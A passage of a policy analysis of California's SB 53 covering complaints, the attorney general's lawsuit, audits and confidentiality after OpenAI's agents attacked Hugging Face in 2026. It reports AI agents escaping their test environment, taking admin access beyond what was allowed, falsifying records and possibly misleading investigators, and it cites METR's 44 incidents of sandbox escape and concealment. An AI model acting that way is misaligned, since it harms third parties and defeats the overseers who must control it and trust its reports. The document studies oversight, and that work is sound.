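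Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this. Its published results are mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside laboratory's test of multi-stage attacks. But US government testers saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The company assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though it had assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out.

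On balance, the Midas Project's reading is better, though a court could find the wording unclear. The attorney general would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI did not dispute this in the statements Fortune quoted. If a court accepted OpenAI's defense, developers could settle ambiguities in their frameworks by announcing at release what they had meant, and the duty to comply would mostly bind developers that write clearly.

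The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced any finding on the complaint since then.

The dispute looked less technical after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards before the attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all agents built on its next model, Astra, including those in training and evaluation. It said the monitors could trigger a response to interrupt dangerous activity. Nobody has shown that such a system would have stopped the attack, but it is much closer to what the disputed clause seems to require.

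### The September complaint: missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each category except manipulation has three tiers, from the least to the most dangerous capabilities.

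In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring this framework at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for these models gave no risk tier in any category and had no section on loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

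Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on wording that is firmer in some places than in others. These are the passages that matter most:

- OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- It currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.
- When it decides whether to accept a risk, it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
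- When a model launches, it publishes "details of these assessments" in a system card or elsewhere.

OpenAI does not plainly promise anywhere to publish a tier for every model. Forlini's article overstates the commitment by saying that OpenAI would assign a tier in all four categories. This is particularly true for manipulation, because OpenAI wrote that its approach to that risk was still exploratory and that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it.

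For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be little more than a missing label, because the framework's description of Tier 3 repeats the "Critical" level in the older Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model reached the Critical level, so a reader could work out the tier. The weapons tiers match the older framework's levels in the same way.

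The Preparedness Framework, however, has no category for loss of control. It tracks AI self-improvement and treats autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research. OpenAI published alignment evaluations for Astra, which test whether the model behaves as intended, and it could argue that these are the assessment it promised. But test scores alone do not show how likely or how severe OpenAI thinks a loss of control would be, and OpenAI said it estimates both.

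OpenAI therefore faces a dilemma on this part of the complaint. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in each transparency report. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and left out the conclusion, it may have broken that duty. If it made no assessment, it seems to have violated its own framework. Its best defense is the alignment tests, and it can also point out that the framework describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But an exploratory method can still produce an estimate, and this part of the complaint is stronger than the rest.

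OpenAI has kept editing Astra's system card since then. The change log entries for September 22 and 29 list updated alignment evaluations and an appendix on a new product called dots, but neither mentions risk tiers (OpenAI, 2026).

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta was preparing for AI cases before the intrusion. In February he said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state was then investigating sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced of people without their consent, a harm outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

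California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He also said he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The summary does not mention SB 53.

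Bonta had another source of authority over OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, he negotiated concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The binding agreement provides for an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI neglected those commitments, Bonta might have a claim that did not depend on SB 53.

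On October 1, Attorney General Bonta's office announced that it had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI the day before. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), described an inquiry into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, which is broader than the July attack. A subpoena can also reach matters that the METR and Redwood investigators could not. Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

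Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

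The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community, and the state can ask a court to end it.

Bonta has not publicly explained this choice, but the older laws have practical advantages. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and he is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI. Cal OES had already testified that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which would have made a failure-to-report case harder to win. SB 53 also excuses false statements that were both honest and reasonable, while under the Unfair Competition Law a business can be liable for statements likely to deceive the public even if it made them in good faith.

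Penalties under the older law could still be large. Each violation carries a penalty of only $2,500, but California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled, and 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. Prosecutors could also use a breach of SB 53 to prove part of a case under the older law without seeking SB 53's own penalty. The courts would then not have to settle the open questions in SB 53's penalty clause.

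Four advocacy groups brought a similar case in November, seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of other autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, and they can sue only if they show that they lost money or property. That may be difficult for organizations that no AI agent has attacked.

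### Why a careful company might promise less

The Midas Project could make both complaints because OpenAI had written down something fairly specific. The first also relied on OpenAI's admission that its monitoring fell short. A company that had promised "appropriate" safeguards and described its monitoring in a single sentence would have given critics much less basis for a complaint.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company limiting what it can be held to. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas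 Project's case, that the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy.

Anthropic had not offered the voluntary policy as its compliance document, so fear of SB 53 does not explain that second change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, gave a different reason, writing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to those capabilities could have forced a slowdown while competitors continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. But if a precise voluntary promise can distort a company's judgment of its own models, a legally binding one could too.

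OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical cybersecurity level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework classifies the same capability as Tier 3 but attaches no specific consequence to it. The newer document also lacks the clause at the center of the February complaint, so the Midas Project would have a harder time making that case today. OpenAI published it three months after the complaint, but European requirements are at least as likely to explain the timing, because the document also serves as a summary for the EU's code of practice.

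No published study appears to score companies' frameworks on SB 53's ten required subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that rigorous public assessments would help regulators judge whether frameworks meet legal requirements and find gaps in those requirements. The table roughly compares OpenAI's framework with the ten subjects.

| Subject in SB 53 | OpenAI's commitment | Could an outsider show a breach? |
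|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Its approach is "informed by" several named standards | Hardly |
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers for most risks; most loss-of-control tiers are exploratory | Partly |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" measures, not listed by tier | Hardly |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Tests before release; no release if the remaining risk exceeds an undefined acceptable level | Only if it skipped the tests |
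| Third-party assessment | It "may" seek outside input | No |
| Revising the framework | Assessment at least every 12 months; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Encryption, access controls, logging and other named measures | Yes, with inside information |
| Critical safety incidents | A response plan and reports within legal deadlines | Partly |
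| Internal governance | Legal reviews; a board committee oversees material changes | Yes, with inside information |
| Risks from internal use | Covered "in some cases" | Hardly |

OpenAI's commitments are firmest on procedures and security and vaguest on how dangerous a model may be before the company must act. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because nobody can reliably measure loss of control, and a company that set a precise threshold might be pretending to know more than it does. OpenAI has no such excuse on outside assessment, where it could easily have written "will" instead of "may".

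SB 53 somewhat limits vagueness, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a framework that leaves out a required subject. But to penalize a vague description, he would have to argue that it is no description at all, which is harder than proving that a company skipped a promised test. A developer must also follow the version of its framework in force at the time, so loosening a promise later does not excuse an earlier breach and helps only with future models.

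Companies did not always keep precise promises before the law took effect either. Gallagher writes that in August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 would now let the state challenge such a decision, provided that xAI had put the limit in its binding framework. A company that has already released a model over such a limit has an obvious reason to leave it out.

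The policy analyst Dean Ball considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts this but objects to letting each company write its own standards. She points to accounting, where an expert private board, supervised by a federal regulator, sets the standards instead of each company. A common minimum would penalize candid developers less, because a developer could no longer lower its legal risk by promising less than its competitors. Someone would still have to set the minimum for risks that developers themselves describe as exploratory.

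## Independent audits

The Midas Project had to base both of its complaints on documents that OpenAI had published. The attorney general can demand a company's internal records once he opens an investigation, but SB 53 provides for no routine outside check on whether a developer follows its framework. The July 2025 version of the bill included one, but the legislature deleted it before the final vote.

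### The deleted requirement

The July text would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030. The auditor would have reported on whether the company complied with its own safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the attorney general would have received the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later audit bill.

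The final law requires only that a large developer describe its use of third parties, in its framework and in each transparency report. A developer that uses no third parties can comply by saying so.

Even if the legislature had kept the audit clause, it would not have required an audit of OpenAI in 2026, because it would not have taken effect until 2030. Critics have a better case with SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits starting in 2026. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years and could have improved auditing in time for the summer's attacks.

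### The arguments over audits

The main argument for audits is that outsiders cannot check what a company says about itself. Someone who reads a transparency report can compare it with the framework, but cannot see a test the company ran but left out of the report, or a monitoring system that staff switched off.

The committee's analysis cites an audit of booking software that American Airlines offered to other airlines in the 1980s. The audit found that the software put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive. Someone could have discovered that by running searches, but customers can't examine much of what SB 53 covers, such as the use of an unreleased model inside a company.

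Anthropic has moved toward this view. In 2024 it expected some outside testing to become a legal requirement, but wanted industry, government and academics to try different systems first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and auditing, and block the release of any that fail. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give an evaluator an unredacted copy of the company's risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism freely.

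Business groups reply that there are hardly any AI auditors. In a letter about another California bill, which the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the supply "virtually non-existent". They said the field had no standard procedures, no professional rules for holding bad auditors accountable, and too few resources for such complex work. They also wanted auditors to have a duty to protect trade secrets.

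The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, would rather have companies run risk-management programs and write impact assessments than undergo independent audits. These measures may well make companies more careful, but each company writes its own impact assessment, so outsiders would still have difficulty checking its claims.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents for METR and Redwood Research, raises a more troubling doubt. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

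This objection is strong against audits of whether a model is safe, but weaker against audits of whether a company kept its promises, which is all the July text would have required. An auditor can check whether a promised test took place before a release without a theory of loss of control. But such an audit can be no more demanding than the company's framework. If a developer has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has little to check.

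### The METR and Redwood inquiry into OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is the best available example of what outsiders can learn when a company voluntarily gives them access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and suggest changes. METR and Redwood, however, published their own analysis.

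The investigators agreed on the terms with OpenAI on July 29, 2026. The version of the report that Redwood Research published lists seven questions. Six of them cover which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior.

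OpenAI limited the examination to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. (Fortune gives the agreed period as July 7 to 13.) These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The investigators also agreed not to assess:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were;
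- how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the attack;
- whether its planned fixes would work.

An auditor checking compliance with a safety framework would have started with most of these subjects. The inquiry produced a detailed account of what the agents did but no judgment of the company.

OpenAI was generous with data within those limits. It supplied transcripts and let the investigators question nine of its researchers in some depth. But the investigators could not run the main model involved, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. For their first visit, which they expected to be the only one, OpenAI gave them transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple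 search for agents that had used the main message board.

The investigators write that they significantly expanded and revised the report because of the two extra visits. This reflects well on OpenAI, but a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first two days and left the public with a less accurate report. The deleted clause in SB 53 would have given an auditor the right to access the necessary material.

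The inquiry also gives some idea of the cost. Greenblatt and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models over six days. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company SB 53 treats as large. A full yearly audit would cost more because it would need more people and time, but these companies could afford it.

Finding enough capable auditors may be harder. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about what happened. An auditor with legal powers would face the same problem, perhaps with less expertise.

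A company can give outsiders access to sensitive records without making them public. OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning but controlled what they published. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning, while the public report could quote only 30. The investigators were free to describe the terms of the inquiry and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said it had not, apart from the redactions they marked in the text.

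In a footnote, the investigators disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. A legal requirement for audits would remove the fear of not being invited, but auditors would still want to keep their clients unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

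Even with these limits, the inquiry revealed far more than an incident report under SB 53 would have, since the state's form requires only a short description and a few basic facts. The inquiry provided the evidence that agents had falsified their records. It also established that agents had gained full administrator access to an internal software repository on June 26, nine days before OpenAI began a security investigation.

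### METR's reviews of other companies' models

METR had also examined AI companies before anything went publicly wrong. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping sandboxes and trying to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. SB 53 would have made few if any of these public, because its incident definitions mostly require an injury and companies send their assessments of internal use to Cal OES in confidence.

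In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess. They did so mainly because the models still had limited capabilities, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

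METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. METR concluded from those examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify what they redact, but readers can seldom tell from the description that the missing passage would change the conclusion.

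This review was less extensive than the one at OpenAI. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's document and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected better terms for future reviews because Anthropic had since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

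METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even the July text, which would have required developers to notify the attorney general of a crossed threshold, would have left them to decide whether they had crossed it. METR's doubt shows that an outside reviewer may judge this differently.

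### Illinois requires what California dropped

Illinois has since adopted a law, SB 315, that is much like SB 53 but requires independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the audits begin in 2028 and calls SB 315 the first state law to require large frontier developers to have them every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although OpenAI's trade association opposed even a voluntary scheme in California.

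SB 315 uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 and requires a similar framework. Each developer hires its own auditor, who must have access to all the material reasonably necessary for the work. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill shortly before Pritzker signed it, the audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
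- any material departures from it, with the reasons and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report. The state attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

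Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has such standards, but frontier AI does not yet, as business groups correctly point out. Early auditors will therefore have considerable freedom to decide how thorough to be, and the developer that pays them may prefer a less thorough auditor. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest in the audit report, which helps a little, but the public summary may leave them out.

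Californians may benefit from these audits too. The same few companies fall under both laws, and a developer has good reason to use one framework for both states. If an auditor in Illinois found that a company had skipped a promised safety test, the published summary could give California's attorney general a reason to investigate under SB 53.

### California's audit laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two audit bills, SB 813 by State Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assembly member Bauer-Kahan. The laws regulate auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Some coverage, including Ramos's headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, wrongly suggested that California had restored the audit requirement it took out of SB 53.

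The text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states that it does not require any company that develops, deploys or operates AI to undergo an audit. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess the market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the framework as voluntary.

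Earlier versions of SB 813 rewarded companies more for taking part. One would have protected a developer from liability for harm if an approved private body had certified its model, and a later one would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. The Business Software Alliance feared that even this would push companies into defensive audits, since a jury might wonder why a developer had not had one. This pressure is probably the law's best chance of influencing frontier developers.

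The June version of the bill would also have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI. Amendments on August 24 removed both the commission and the instruction to write standards, so California will approve expert auditors without setting the standards they use to assess models.

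AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer that voluntarily paid for a check of its SB 53 compliance would seem to need a registered auditor. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, which would have given them less reason to please a future employer.

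Business groups have made two objections to audits that are each reasonable alone but together would prevent a state from ever starting. The Chamber and its allies argued that California should not require audits while the profession lacked standards and credentials. When the state later set out to create credentials, the Business Software Alliance called it premature because the legislature had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an audit. The 2030 deadline in SB 53's deleted clause was a sensible solution, because the auditors' register is due a year earlier and would have been ready in time.

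California does require independent audits of companion chatbot operators. Under SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, auditors must check whether operators comply with the law's child-safety rules, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general would write professional standards for the auditors. The legislature could have taken the same approach to frontier developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

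### The promise to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline is a year before Illinois's audits start, and the six companies include all those most likely to be large frontier developers under SB 53.

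The promise is voluntary, however, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors should apply. How much the public learns will depend on whether anyone publishes the results and whether the auditors can examine past incidents. Auditors who work only as private advisers may reveal nothing, but auditors with the freedom that Anthropic proposed for evaluators could reveal much more than the public learns through SB 53.

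### What different checks could have revealed

The kind of check matters a great deal, as three cases from 2026 show. The table lists what each kind would probably have revealed in those cases if it had been in force at the time.

| Case | SB 53's disclosures | Yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois or SB 53's July text | METR's voluntary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff noticed agents' forbidden internet access in May | No clear duty to disclose it | Likely to find it, perhaps months later, if the auditor examined how warnings reached senior staff | Outside the dates OpenAI set for the inquiry |
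| OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without safeguards that critics say its framework required | OpenAI described its monitoring and defended its reading of the rule | An independent reading of the rule and a check of which safeguards existed | Safeguards were outside the inquiry's scope |
| Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested | A summary could leave this out | Only if Anthropic's framework promised a certain standard of monitoring | METR found it in the unredacted report |

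A compliance audit would have been most useful in the OpenAI cases, because the company had made fairly specific promises and its staff held the records that could show whether it had kept them. Such an audit would probably have missed the problem at Anthropic, whose legally binding framework attaches no firm safeguards to its risk tiers. METR found that problem by asking whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, which is harder to judge than whether the company had followed its rules. Illinois will require auditors to check only whether developers follow their own rules, so a developer with a vague framework could pass every audit and still have weak safeguards.

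## Trade secrets, confidential filings and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires no outside audit, so the public and the state learn about a developer mainly from the documents it publishes, the reports it files and the employees who speak up. The law lets companies remove sensitive passages from the published documents, keeps the reports secret and gives its new whistleblower protection to only some employees.

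### Redactions

A frontier developer may redact its framework or a transparency report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It may also leave out anything that another federal or state law requires it to withhold. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

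A company only has to describe a redaction as far as the reason for it allows. Suppose a company replaces two paragraphs on how it guards its model weights with a note that it has withheld details of access controls for security reasons. A reader learns what the paragraphs were about, but not whether the controls are effective.

Because redactions must be "necessary", a company may not remove a test result just because it is embarrassing. Enforcing that limit requires comparing the redacted version with the original, but SB 53 gives no official an express right to read the original. The attorney general could subpoena it during an investigation, but would first need grounds to open one, and the best evidence might be in the redacted passage.

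SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's 2025 bill would have let the state's attorney general and homeland security division read a developer's safety plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Under either bill, officials could have checked a company's redactions without first suspecting wrongdoing.

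In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued for more secrecy, saying that making developers justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose trade secrets and security information in the first place. This is a reasonable argument against publication, since a competitor could copy a valuable testing method and an intruder could study a description of a company's defenses. It is a weaker argument against letting the attorney general read the unredacted original, because prosecutors routinely handle companies' confidential records. Someone could still steal the state's copy, but officials could reduce that risk by reading the document at the company's offices.

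### Confidential filings

The public can read a redacted framework but cannot see incident reports or summaries of the risks from internal use at all. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, developers send both to the agency through an online portal, which also accepts incident reports from the public. SB 53 exempts these filings from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. The exemption has no time limit and applies even to a report that contains nothing sensitive.

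California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any new limit on access to public records. The Legislature justified keeping the filings confidential by saying that publishing them might endanger the public or make an incident harder to handle.

Under SB 53, Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to personnel with a specific need to know, so it is unclear whether legislators could read them.

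The internal-use summaries are the state's only regular source of information about unreleased models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI used only internally.

Security is a good reason to keep some of this material confidential. A useful summary might explain which monitoring system a model had evaded and how, which could help someone planning to steal or misuse the model. The business groups wanted "ironclad safeguards" for the filings and considered a three-month schedule unnecessary.

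They supported their case with a passage from the governor's working group that is narrower than their argument. The group wrote that companies can make general details about risks public without undermining security. It wanted more care with specific vulnerabilities, including advance notice to the people who could fix them. This supports withholding how a model evaded its monitors, but not the fact that it did. The legislature could have required a redacted public version of each summary, as it did for assessments of released models.

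### Doubts about compliance

Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether companies are filing anything. At the August 10, 2026 hearing on AI and cybersecurity, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the CalMatters transcript. She did not accuse any particular company or point to a missing document.

Just before this, she said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. She may also have meant the thresholds for being covered by the law, since later in the hearing she listed what seem to be its computing and revenue tests alongside the death and dollar figures.

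Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they have used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other counts put the number of large developers at five or more. Anthropic published a framework to satisfy the law, so the institute's list probably omits companies that consider themselves covered. But if a company disclosed neither its computing power nor its filings, the public would have little basis for saying it had broken the law.

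Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether the portal had received any reports. Snow said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold, but he did not answer the question. He also said Cal OES could receive quarterly summaries from large developers, but did not say whether any had arrived. A large developer that had assessed the risks of internal use and followed the standard schedule should have sent about two summaries by then.

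Snow's testimony suggests that the state was still preparing. After the summer's incidents, its cybersecurity center briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties and scheduled more meetings. Seven months after the law took effect, the center was still writing procedures for responding to a serious report.

Cal OES could settle much of the doubt by announcing how many developers had filed summaries. Doing so would reveal no secrets, and nothing in SB 53 appears to forbid it. In August, Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

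### The first yearly summaries

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Each must aggregate its information, remove names, and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

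Johnson (2025), a CalMatters reporter, expected the Cal OES report to show more clearly how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but the public will not learn which models pose the threat. Anonymity is also harder to preserve because the law covers so few companies. If Cal OES had reviewed a single incident in which hundreds of agents attacked another company, any useful description would identify OpenAI. The agency would have to either reveal the developer or omit almost all the detail.

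Several things will probably be missing from the summaries altogether:

- the Hugging Face intrusion, if Cal OES still believes that it fell below the threshold and nobody has reported it;
- the risks that developers found in their own internal use of models, which neither summary has to cover;
- incidents that members of the public reported and Cal OES chose not to review;
- warnings from employees outside the covered group, since the attorney general only has to summarize reports made under the new whistleblower chapter;
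- the names of developers that failed to file.

A report of no incidents would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that events caused too little harm to qualify, or that a company decided not to report an incident.

### Whom the whistleblower chapter covers

Employees may know what a company has left out of its filings. Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who reported a danger, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The September 5 rewrite limited the new protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

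LawAI finds this definition ambiguous. A court could read it to cover only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risk, or a large share of a laboratory's staff. The whistleblower chapter's definition of a critical safety incident gives some support to the broad reading because, unlike the definition for company reports, it includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. An information security engineer who protects the weights against theft therefore has a fairly good claim to be a covered employee, even if they don't test models for dangerous abilities.

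A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the violation or danger.

The whistleblower chapter protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The chapter does not protect employees who tell a journalist or post a warning online. It also does not protect public statements like the letter calling for slower development that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed, as Mission Local reported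 in September 2026.

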